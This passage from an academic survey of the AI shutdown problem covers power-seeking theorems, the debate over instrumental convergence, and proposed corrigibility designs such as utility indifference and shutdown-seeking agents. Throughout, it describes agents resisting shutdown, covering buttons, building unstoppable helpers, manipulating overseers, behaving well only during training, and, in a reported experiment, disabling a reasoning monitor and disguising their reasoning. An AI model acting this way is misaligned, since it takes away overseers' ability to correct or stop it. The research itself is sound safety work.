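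Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would find such costs low. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right about costs like scratched paintwork, which matter only to a robot that cares about paintwork. But c also includes time the agent could have spent on its goal, and a more capable agent can usually waste less of that time.

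### Swapping rewards between states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the first step precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by fixing the world and varying the goal. The world is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and the goal is a reward function that gives each state a number. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. It has a reward like any other state, since an agent may care about what happens after it stops.

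Suppose the coffee robot can shut down for good or settle for good in the kitchen, the lobby or the office. Its reward per step is 9 for shutdown, 6 for the kitchen, 4 for the lobby and 1 for the office. If the robot is patient enough, only the state it ends up in matters, so it shuts down. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and the kitchen, the robot goes to the kitchen instead. It also stays on if we instead swap the original rewards for shutdown and the lobby, or shutdown and the office.

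Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three partners that don't, and no two such functions share a partner. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. If the four rewards are instead drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is again best for one reward function in four. With 99 other lasting states, it would be best for one in 100.

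The general theorem needs a way to compare the options that two choices leave open. For each policy π and starting state s, Turner and colleagues record how often the agent will visit every state, with later visits discounted:

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb E[\mathbf e_{s_t}]$$

Here **e** is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step t and a 0 for every other state. The value of the policy is the sum of each entry of **f** multiplied by that state's reward. Each **f** counts as one option. One choice leaves at least as many options as another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option after the second choice into an option after the first. If the agent also can't reach the same states by some other action, at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the first choice as favour the second. So "most" in the theorem means at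 least half, counting every permutation equally.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state. It is the average, over reward functions, of the best value the agent can get from there, leaving out the reward of the state it is already in:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

If rewards are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one reward. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other lasting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards, so an agent that avoids shutdown is seeking power in this sense.

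An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The agent has one extra place to settle if it goes to the first state, but for most reward functions going through that state is a detour.

### Patience, and other limits of the theorem

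The one-in-four figure assumes a very patient robot. Suppose that the robot has to spend one step in a corridor before it can enter any of the three rooms, whereas shutdown takes effect at once. Rewards are again independent and even between 0 and 1. A robot with a discount factor of 0 looks only at the next state, so it compares shutdown with the corridor, and each wins half the time. In general, shutdown is best with probability

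$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\gamma}{4}$$

which is 0.275 when γ is 0.9 and approaches one quarter as γ approaches 1. More patience makes the corridor's own reward matter less and the choice of rooms matter more.

This is why Turner and colleagues have two kinds of result. One holds for every discount factor but needs a symmetry between the two choices that few environments have and the corridor lacks. The other concerns agents that maximize average reward over an endless run, and it applies much more widely. It implies that such agents tend not to end up in any one lasting state, and so tend to avoid shutdown. For example, in the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of ways to go on. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's actual score.

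The theorem concerns optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues note that trained agents are rarely optimal and often see only part of their world. They expect the main conclusions to apply to such agents too, but don't claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some permutations are more likely than others.

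*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later extended the result to agents that don't choose optimally. It covers any way of choosing that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes, as long as changing the utilities can change the choice. Because the result comes from the number of options, an agent that always picked the *worst* of the coffee robot's four states would also avoid shutdown for three in four reward functions.

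### What counts as one option?

If the answer depends only on counting options, it can be changed by dividing the world into states differently. Thorstad's example is what he calls the Dreamland Problem. Suppose the coffee robot's designers replace its shutdown state with 97 harmless states in which it counts sheep. The robot can stay in any of these or move between them, but it can never leave them. The three rooms are still available. One of the sheep-counting states is now best for 97 reward functions in 100, so by the same reasoning most robots would choose to count sheep forever.

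A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then there is an easy remedy for shutdown resistance. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see the 97 states as similar and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathizes with that answer, but a defender who gives it can no longer rely on the count, because the three rooms might be similar to the robot too. If the rooms always have equal rewards, they count as one option, and shutdown is best for half of the goals instead of a quarter.

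I think the most serious problem with reading the fraction as a probability is that the rewards of different states are far from independent. A goal about coffee, money or chess makes huge numbers of outcomes equally good, and we can't tell which states have similar rewards without knowing something about the goal.

Thorstad also objects that an agent maximizes its own values, not permutations of them. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would favour robbery, but it isn't luck that he lacks the swapped values, because his upbringing was never as likely to produce them as the ones he has. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the permutations that favour crime, but counting them is little help in predicting what he will do.

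He also objects that Turner and colleagues argue for the wrong premise. Showing that agents avoid shutdown doesn't show that they want to disempower humanity, and the argument for catastrophe needs them to want that. This objection matters for arguments about existential risk, but it doesn't challenge the claim about shutdown.

### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow concedes a lot to defenders of convergence. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Her desires assign a number to every complete way the world might be. Before the draw, we expect the same number for every world, and we think each number is equally likely to be any given amount above or below that expectation. Knowing one world's number wouldn't help us predict another's. Gallow then asks which actions Sia's desires would make rational.

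For a single decision, his answer is that any two actions are equally likely to be the better one. This is compatible with the one-in-four result, because shutdown beats each of the kitchen, the lobby and the office for half of all reward functions, but beats all three at once for only a quarter. The thesis depends on whether the plans that keep an agent running, taken together, are more likely to contain the best one.

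Gallow finds the same effect in sequences of decisions. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and the value she places on each is drawn independently from the same distribution, the first has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. He concludes that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that allow more choices later.

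Gallow denies that this bias is the same as favouring survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. She is more likely to play, because roulette leaves more possible choices ahead, although four rounds would kill her more often than not. The bias therefore depends on the situation, but permanent shutdown is usually the option that leaves no further choices. In a simple choice between shutting down and carrying on, the bias Gallow describes and Turner's theorem both point towards carrying on.

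Gallow finds two other biases. One is that Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, if her desires follow a normal distribution. The expected utility of an action with four equally likely results is the average of four draws from that distribution, so it tends to be closer to the mean than the utility of an action with one certain result. When Sia has two certain actions and one with four equally likely results, she chooses the uncertain one about 28 per cent of the time and each of the others about 36 per cent. This bias might favour shutdown, since Gallow suggests that keeping a novel and disruptive agent running could make the future harder to predict.

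The last bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can keep them and choose between two prizes, or adopt new ones that will make her choose the first prize. She may also care which desires she has, so there are three possible results, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If the values she assigns to the three results are drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability that she keeps her desires is two in three. An agent with this bias might resist a shutdown meant to change its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue against the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

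A bias can make an action more likely than its alternatives without making it likely. Gallow illustrates this with people's preference for round numbers. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. He concludes that the biases give at most weak support to the view that superintelligence would be catastrophic by default.

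The independence assumption is open to the same doubt as in Turner's theorem, since most goals would make similar worlds similarly good. Gallow agreed with critics of a draft that the assumption to challenge is how he spreads probability over desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead. He also said he had no idea whether the bias towards more choices or the bias against leaving things to chance would be stronger in a case one critic described.

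### What training leaves open

An AI system's goals depend on its training, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the reward functions consistent with that training. They call these the training-compatible goal set and assume that the agent learns a goal from it. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

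*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an agent that visits some states during training and not others. The reward function it learns must produce optimal behaviour in the visited states but can assign any rewards to the rest. The agent then reaches a new state where one action shuts it down permanently and the others lead to further unvisited states. At least one of these states is recurrent, meaning that some policy is certain to return the agent to it whenever it leaves.

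If a learned reward function makes shutdown optimal, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurrent state means that shutdown is no longer optimal for a sufficiently patient agent. Both the original and the swapped reward function are compatible with training, because they differ only in states the agent never reached in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that all training-compatible reward functions are equally likely, so the agent is at least as likely to have learned one that makes avoiding shutdown optimal as one that makes shutdown optimal.

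Suppose the coffee robot was trained in one building and now works in another, where it can shut down for good or settle in any of nine rooms it has never seen. If it is very patient, the argument implies that its chance of shutting down is at most one in ten. More rooms would lower that limit.

Thorstad objects to the equal likelihoods. Most people who come across an unattended albino snake will not steal it, even if they have never seen one before, because they have learned about theft in other situations. It makes no difference that they could also kill it or use it to frighten children. He argues that AI systems likewise learn general features of situations, so a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

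The swap fails if the robot has learned rewards for features instead of individual states. Suppose its reward depends only on whether someone has asked it to stop and whether it then stopped. If people asked it to stop in the first building, training has already fixed those rewards. Lowering the reward for the shutdown state in the new building would also lower the reward for obeying in the first building, so the reward function would no longer fit the training.

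I think Thorstad is right that equal likelihood is implausible for present systems. But his objection shows only that training constrains behaviour in new situations, not that it does so in the direction people want. If nobody asked the robot to stop during training, then training may not have settled how it responds to such a request. Thorstad himself supports including plenty of shutdown requests in training.

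An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong feature of its training environment. He describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to shrink as systems become more capable and see more situations, and notes that many known examples involve very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. This is some evidence that the model understood the task's unstated limits, but a model's account of what it would do is weak evidence of how it would act.

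*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) raises the possibility that a system with undesirable goals might behave well in training because it predicts that supervisors would otherwise penalize it. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the goals that led to it. Once the system recognized that training was over, it could act on those goals more directly, so its behaviour in training wouldn't settle what it would do afterwards.

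### Several goals at once

The first step of the convergence argument considers one goal at a time, but an agent may have many, and some, such as Thorstad's example of respecting human preferences, may conflict with staying on. Similarly, Thorstad would find the money from a bank robbery useful, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that self-preservation serves one of an agent's goals therefore doesn't show that it serves all of them together.

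Such a goal raises c, as does the safeguard LeCun proposed. A modest increase would stop the robot with one cup to deliver from disabling its button, but the robot with 100 cups would still disable its button because it has much more to gain.

Thorstad accepts that an agent could be misaligned in this way, either by giving too little weight to the harm of disempowering people or by valuing some other goal so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm. He argues that nobody has shown that training will produce either kind of misalignment to a catastrophic degree. Ordinary misalignment could be much milder, such as valuing green tea slightly too highly. He adds that an existential catastrophe would defeat many goals, so an agent with those goals would have a reason to accept a shutdown that prevented the catastrophe.

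### Which premises are in dispute

The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics. Turner and Gallow both find that when the rewards of different futures are drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent tends to avoid the choice that leaves only one future. They disagree about whether real goals resemble goals drawn this way, and Thorstad also asks how training carries over to new situations.

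The case for the first step may be stronger for goals people choose than for random ones. People build machines to do work, and most work gets done better when the machine is on. This makes V_on higher than V_off, however many random goals favor running. It remains uncertain whether the machine will also care enough about people's wish to stop it.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith expects that systems that plan strategically towards problematic objectives will, by default, have incentives to seek power. But he allows that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek it. He notes that evolution was never aimed at producing humans who don't seek power, whereas developers could try to produce machines that don't.

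Sharadin also argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the first step needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts he considers don't support the dangerous version of the thesis. For example, staying on raises the chance of coffee compared with being switched off, but not compared with handing the cup to a reliable colleague.

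In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim is of limited use for predicting what artificial agents will do. He thinks it is more predictive when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The shutdown inequality suggests one reason. When an agent would gain only a little by disabling the button, a modest competing goal can outweigh the gain. But control over everything that bears on its goal could be worth far more to the agent than whatever it gives up to get that control.

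## Can the utilities be set so that the agent leaves the button alone?

An agent has no reason to influence its shutdown button if V_on and V_off are equal, so designers might try to choose utilities that keep them equal. Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for such a utility function. An agent that maximizes it should:

1. shut down when someone presses the button
2. have no incentive to prevent a press
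3. have no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it
4. build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal

Soares and colleagues considered penalizing the agent for blocking the button or deceiving people, but found this unsatisfactory. An agent that would gain by staying on still has a reason to search for a way to do so that the penalties don't cover. The researchers think nobody should build a system that runs such a search, even if its builders expect the search to fail. They compare the penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

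A simpler idea is to set the utility of shutting down to the most the agent could get from normal operation. For the coffee robot on a dry day, that is 10. But the two values stay equal only until the robot learns something new. If it finds the floor is wet, V_on falls to 8, and the robot gains by getting itself shut down. If the office orders another 99 cups, V_on rises, and the robot gains by covering its button.

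### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, had devised a technique, utility indifference, that keeps the two values equal as the agent's expectations change. It uses two utility functions. U_N describes the normal goal, and U_S ranks shutting down properly above anything else the agent could do after a press. If a₁, o and a₂ are the first action, the observation and the final action in the three-step model, the agent's combined utility is

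$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\[2pt] U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does}\end{cases}$$

with the correction term

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a_1]$$

The first part of f adds the normal utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second part subtracts the shutdown utility it expects after one. The agent's final action can't change f, so after a press the agent takes the action with the highest U_S and shuts down.

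Suppose the agent thinks that a₁ leads to a press with probability p. Its expected utility is then

$$\begin{aligned}
EU(a_1) &= (1-p)\,E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a_1] + p\,\big(E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a_1] + f(a_1)\big)\\
&= (1-p)\,E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a_1] + p\,E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a_1]\\
&= E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a_1]
\end{aligned}$$

The probability of a press, p, no longer affects the agent's choice. The agent still estimates p accurately, but it chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

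For example, suppose covering the button lets the coffee cool, which lowers the robot's utility from 10 to 9. With the correction, the robot expects a utility of 10 if it doesn't cover the button and 9 if it does, whether the chance of a press is 0.2 or 0.99, so it leaves the button alone.

Utility indifference therefore meets the first requirement, and arguably the fifth, since the agent pursues its normal goal until someone presses the button. It also stops the agent from giving up normal utility to prevent or cause a press, but this isn't enough to meet the second and third requirements. The technique doesn't meet the fourth at all.

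### Unstoppable helpers and convenient presses

Suppose the coffee robot is programming a trolley to help it carry cups. Programming the trolley to stop when someone presses the robot's button would take a moment longer, which lowers U_N from 10 to 9.999. If the robot leaves out this feature, the trolley will keep rolling through the office after a press, and U_S is −1,000 for that outcome.

| Trolley | Utility without a press | U_S after a press | f | Total after a press |
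|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppable | 9.999 | 0 | 9.999 | 9.999 |
| Unstoppable | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The robot builds the unstoppable trolley even if it is 99 per cent sure that someone will press the button, because the correction term rises to cancel the loss in shutdown utility. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will accept any loss in shutdown utility, however large, for even the smallest gain in normal utility. Their example is an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery.

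The fault is hard to remove because the fourth and fifth requirements are in tension. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer until someone presses the button can't give up any normal utility to prepare for a press. But an agent that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues leave open how much it should use.

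The agent can also gain by arranging a press after bad news. Suppose it is waiting for a coin toss, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The coin is no less likely to land tails, but if it does, the agent gets the same utility as if it had landed heads, so it builds the arm.

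The coffee robot could use this trick on its two routes. The corridor had an expected utility of 7 and the long way 8. If the robot fits itself with a sensor that presses the button after a spill, the corridor's expected utility rises to 10, so the robot takes the corridor even though it still spills the coffee on one trip in ten. By the same reasoning, an agent could take a wild gamble as long as it could arrange for the button to be pressed whenever the gamble failed.

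An agent may also prevent a press that would follow good news. If an arm already presses the button on heads, watching has an expected utility of 0, and removing the arm raises the expected utility to 5. Likewise, if people tend to stop the agent after something that is very good news under U_N, the agent has a reason to manipulate them into behaving differently. If it can't reach the button itself, it may commit to doing damage after bad news so that people press the button.

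Soares and colleagues liken this to evidential reasoning, because the agent treats an unpressed button as evidence of good luck. They suggest that reasoning about what would happen if circumstances were different might fix it, but they think the problem of the unstoppable helpers is harder.

### Calculating the compensation later

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) kept the idea of compensation but based it on the state of the world at the moment of the press. He tested it on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars per step. Each petrol car has a reward of 2 and each electric car 1. After six steps, the public turns against petrol cars and presses a button that changes their reward to −2. In any step, the agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and lobby for an earlier or later press.

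Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the press whenever lobbying had any effect. If one step of lobbying could delay the press by two steps or more, the press never came. Holtman could remove the incentive by raising the reward for an electric car after the press to exactly 2, but at 2.5 the agent lobbied for an earlier press. Designers would have to find the right number before they started the agent, because it could lobby to influence any number they chose later.

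Holtman's agent calculates the balance itself. If x is the state of the world when someone presses the button, the correction is

$$f_c(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x)$$

where V_N(x) is the value of pursuing the normal goal from x onwards, and V_S(x) is the value of pursuing the shutdown goal from there. With this correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric ones. It never lobbied at any of the five levels of lobbying power that Holtman compared.

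The correction also removes the benefit of building an arm to press the button on tails. After tails, the agent could have got only 0 from its normal goal, so V_N(x) is 0 and pressing the button no longer makes up for the coin landing tails.

But the agent still plans as if it will pursue its normal goal forever. In one run, it stopped production in the sixth step to build a faster petrol line, but the button was pressed at the end of that step and it never used the line. It also would not give up one car to protect equipment it would need to make electric cars after the press. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent could no longer achieve some minimum value under the shutdown goal. The agent then protected the equipment. He also added a sixth requirement, that the agent should maintain whatever it needs for a successful shutdown.

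Holtman claims that his agent meets all of the requirements, but it is doubtful whether it meets the one about building other agents. In his simulation, the agent could build a second petrol line that obeyed stop signals or one that didn't, at the same cost. It was indifferent between them unless the penalty was included, in which case it built the stoppable line. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* argued that, without the penalty, the agent would prefer an unstoppable machine.

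Both can be right because they describe different machines. Holtman's stoppable line waits for a signal from the main agent, which would never send one while pursuing its normal goal. The critic's machine responds to the button directly, so it would stop making petrol cars after a press even in the imagined future where the main agent carries on as normal. This lowers V_N(x), so the agent without the penalty does better with a machine that ignores the button.

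The penalty also does not cover some helpers. Suppose the agent builds one that makes only petrol engines. The shutdown goal counts only finished cars, so it gives the agent no reason to make this helper stoppable. Holtman relies on the expectation that a capable agent will usually want to keep control of its helpers in case its plans change.

Holtman also tested whether the agent would keep its correction. In one simulation, a visitor offered it extra petrol cars if it deleted the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. But a very large penalty could let an attacker extort cars by threatening to change the reward function, even if the threat was barely credible.

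The correction also leaves in place any reason to tamper with the button that comes from the normal goal itself. The agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised car production in that step by 1 per cent, and left it alone when tampering lowered production by 1 per cent. Holtman therefore recommends making the button physically hard to tamper with.

### Imagining the button pressed and unpressed

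Another approach is to stop the agent from drawing any conclusions from the state of the button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe causal indifference, a variant of utility indifference that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

$$E[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})] + E[U_S \mid do(\text{press})]$$

Here "do" means that the calculation sets the state of the button directly, ignoring what would normally cause it. The agent therefore plans for both states but can't gain by making either one more likely.

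This handles both failures of utility indifference. In the coin example, the agent's normal utility is 5 whether or not it builds the arm, because the calculation sets the button to "unpressed" even after tails. If building the arm takes any effort, the agent won't build it. The stoppable trolley now scores 9.999 + 0, while the unstoppable one scores 10 − 1,000, so the coffee robot builds the stoppable one.

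Wentworth and Lorell assign the two calculations to separate subagents within one AI. The first maximizes U_N and acts as if the button will stay unpressed whatever happens. The second maximizes U_S and acts as if someone will certainly press it. Either can veto any action, and the AI then takes a default action, such as doing nothing. The subagents can also make binding agreements with each other.

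Each subagent acts as if it is certain whether the button will be pressed, so both should accept a deal that gives full control to whichever turns out to be right. The AI then responds when the button is pressed. Because both subagents calculate as if nothing they do can affect the button, neither has a reason to manipulate it, though Wentworth and Lorell are less confident of this claim than of the others.

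The vetoes also mean that the AI's first action must be at least as good as the default by both utility functions. The second subagent would veto the unstoppable trolley if doing nothing had a higher U_S than −1,000. Causal indifference adds the two expected utilities, so an agent using it could still build the trolley if the gain in normal utility were more than 1,000.

Choosing the default is difficult. If doing nothing is the best outcome for the second subagent, it will veto everything else and the AI will never act. Designers would therefore need a shutdown utility function that ranks some other action above doing nothing. They would also have to decide how much bargaining power each subagent gets.

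A commenter described an investment that lowers utility by 1 now and raises it by 10 in every later step. The second subagent acts as if a shutdown will come before any of the gains, so it might veto the investment. The reply was that the veto depends on U_S, which need not count the initial loss.

Another commenter pointed out that the AI would bet heavily that the button's state doesn't depend on whether a person presses it. It would lose such bets to anyone with more accurate beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that their AI would have no particular reason to keep the button working, or to avoid killing its operators as a side effect of something else.

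### What people need in order to stay in control

A working button is of little use to people who don't know when to press it. An agent that is indifferent to a press may have no reason to deceive them, but it has no reason to inform them either. Carey and Everitt therefore define control as a property of the agent and the person together. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

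- Obedience. If the person asks for a shutdown, the agent and any subagents it has created shut down with certainty.
- Vigilance. The agent ensures that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping has a higher expected utility for them than letting the agent continue.
- Caution. The expected utility of shutting the agent down is at least zero for the person, where zero is a neutral level.

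The last condition is there because an agent could make itself indispensable. For example, the coffee robot could light a gas ring that only it can turn off. Even if the robot were obedient, a vigilant person would then not ask it to stop, because stopping it would start a fire.

Carey and Everitt proved that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the person an expected utility of at least zero. Whenever stopping is better than continuing, given what the person knows, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping would have an expected utility of at least zero.

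Obedience matters even when an agent could work out what people want. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user came to want only for the chatbot to obey them, its policy would have an expected utility of −1 for them, compared with 0 for shutting down.

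Obedience and vigilance together are provably equivalent to a guarantee that the agent remains at least as good for the person as shutting down, under any change in the person's preferences and behaviour that keeps them vigilant. The guarantee doesn't exclude every kind of manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person could still prefer to let it continue.

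These definitions also show how much the indifference methods assume. Carey and Everitt's result for utility indifference requires that the agent can still obey the person's request no matter what it did first, which isn't true of a robot that has built an unstoppable trolley. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists. But for both methods, Carey and Everitt had to assume that the person will stay vigilant if the agent has no reason to influence the request.

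Their own algorithm maximizes any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It produces a shutdown-instructable agent whenever one is possible. But vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could build an agent to maximize it directly, so they would have much less need for a shutdown button.

Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, tools for detecting lies, and penalties for large or irreversible effects. These don't require full knowledge of what the person values, but the proof requires vigilance with probability 1, which they are unlikely to achieve.

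### Rewarding a prediction instead of a result

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, first gives the agent a way to refuse a shutdown or a change to its goal without losing anything. This removes the agent's reason to cover buttons or deceive people, since refusing is easier. Hudson then changes the reward so that the agent does better by accepting.

For each action, the agent predicts the value it would get under its original goal if it took that action and refused any shutdown. This prediction becomes its reward for choosing the action, whether it refuses or not, with a small bonus δ if it accepts:

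$$R_C(s,a,i) = Q(s,a,\text{refuse}) + \delta\,\mathbf 1[i=\text{accept}]$$

Here Q is the predicted value, i is the choice to accept or refuse, and the last term is δ if the agent accepts and 0 otherwise. The discount factor for the new reward is 0, so the agent considers only its immediate reward. It can still plan ahead, because Q includes the long-term results of each action.

Suppose again that the coffee robot faces a 0.2 chance of a press, that V_off is 0, and that covering the button lowers its utility by 1. With δ = 0.1, the values are:

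| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 8 | 10.1 |
| Cover the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Cover the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes straight to the desk and shuts down if someone asks it to. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't raise that reward by using the action to tamper with its goal or the predictions.

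Hudson proved that an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates and, until someone requests one, performs as well as it would with the original goal. The theorem covers any original goal that doesn't include preserving itself for its own sake. It also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way under either goal. However, if blocking shutdown loses the agent no utility, the agent has no reason to prefer leaving the button alone, so designers must ensure that every action that blocks shutdown loses it at least a little utility.

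The basic transformation lets the robot refuse its own shutdown but doesn't protect its helpers from theirs, so the robot can still build an unstoppable trolley. Hudson's extended version lets the agent refuse on behalf of its helpers too, and adds a penalty for creating any that don't accept updates. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create such helpers, which Hudson doesn't fully define. As a temporary approximation, the list could contain any action that trains a neural network on a goal that resists updates.

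Hudson tested the transformation in a simple simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a target and might receive a shutdown signal on the way. The agent was meant to block signals from an unauthorized channel and accept those from an authorized one, and it usually did so when given the transformed goal. Ordinary training, extra rewards for accepting updates, and a rule that forced the agent to accept them almost never produced this behaviour. In a second test, where the agent picked fruit and might receive a new goal, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation.

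Hudson also gave three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, coding tests that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson warned them in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73 per cent of the time. When Hudson described the transformed goal in the prompt instead, the figure fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. In both cases they cheated about nine times in ten, because the underlying goal was still to pass the tests.

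This is good evidence that the models could follow a description of the transformed goal, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if developers trained them on it, which Hudson didn't try. Even an agent that accepts every shutdown can do serious damage before anyone requests one.

### An agent whose only goal is to shut down

The designs so far try to prevent the agent from seeking its own shutdown, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's only final goal. Its designers would get useful work from it by blocking its access to shutdown until it has done what they want. For instance, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer the agent access in exchange for completing tasks.

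The barriers also work as trip wires. If the agent learns to crack the codes that protect the safe, it should use that skill to reach the button and switch itself off, instead of using it against people. Designers worried about an agent getting online could put the shutdown instructions on a website.

Goldstein and Robinson also think that a shutdown goal is less likely to lead to endless precautions. An agent whose goal is to make at least 1,000 paperclips can never be certain it has succeeded, so it may keep making and counting paperclips to raise the probability that it has. An agent that has shut down can't take further precautions. It might still take some beforehand if it thought that an attempt to shut down might fail and that people might then prevent another.

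They argue that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as computer use below some threshold, and reward the agent in training whenever it pressed a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues are less optimistic about defining it. If an agent runs a building site, for example, stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything it has started could keep parts of the agent running for days.

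Training could also teach the agent the wrong version of the goal. Goldstein and Robinson note that it might come to value pressing the button, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing without shutting down. It might try to shut down as many times as possible. Or it might regard every copy of itself and every similar system as part of itself, and try to destroy the world to make sure they are all off. Even with the intended goal, the agent might resist people who tried to give it a different one.

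The main objection is that an agent that can't reach its own button may provoke people into pressing it, like the coffee robot that throws coffee. Soares and colleagues raised the same objection to setting V_off too high. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be a relatively safe way to fail, because people would shut the agent down, learn what was wrong with the barriers, and build a better version.

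They also suggest a "slow shutdown" for agents that misbehave. People would cut the agent's computing power until it could do almost nothing, but wait some time before switching it off completely. Suppose the coffee robot assigns shutdown a utility of 100, has a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and can earn a shutdown with ten steps of work. Working then has an expected utility of about 90. Throwing coffee has an expected utility of about 100 if people respond by switching the robot off at once, but only about 61 if they keep it barely running for 50 steps first, so the slow shutdown makes the robot prefer to work.

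This works only if people can reduce the agent's power quickly, and if the agent expects them to do that instead of shutting it down. If the agent could frighten people into shutting it down immediately, it would still have a reason to frighten them. Goldstein and Robinson accept that effective barriers might be impossible for a superintelligent agent, but they doubt that anyone could easily show this.

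They also consider using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, and giving other goals to the agents that people actually use. Those agents would have no built-in reason to provoke their users into shutting them down. But they would lack the trip wire, and their new goals could give them reasons to resist shutdown.

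## Does uncertainty about its goal make the agent accept shutdown?

The designs so far give the agent a fixed goal and then try to keep it from interfering with the button. Another approach is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose it tries to give people what they want but doesn't know exactly what that is. If it expects them to switch it off only when it is about to do something they don't want, it has a reason to leave the button working.

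### The off-switch game

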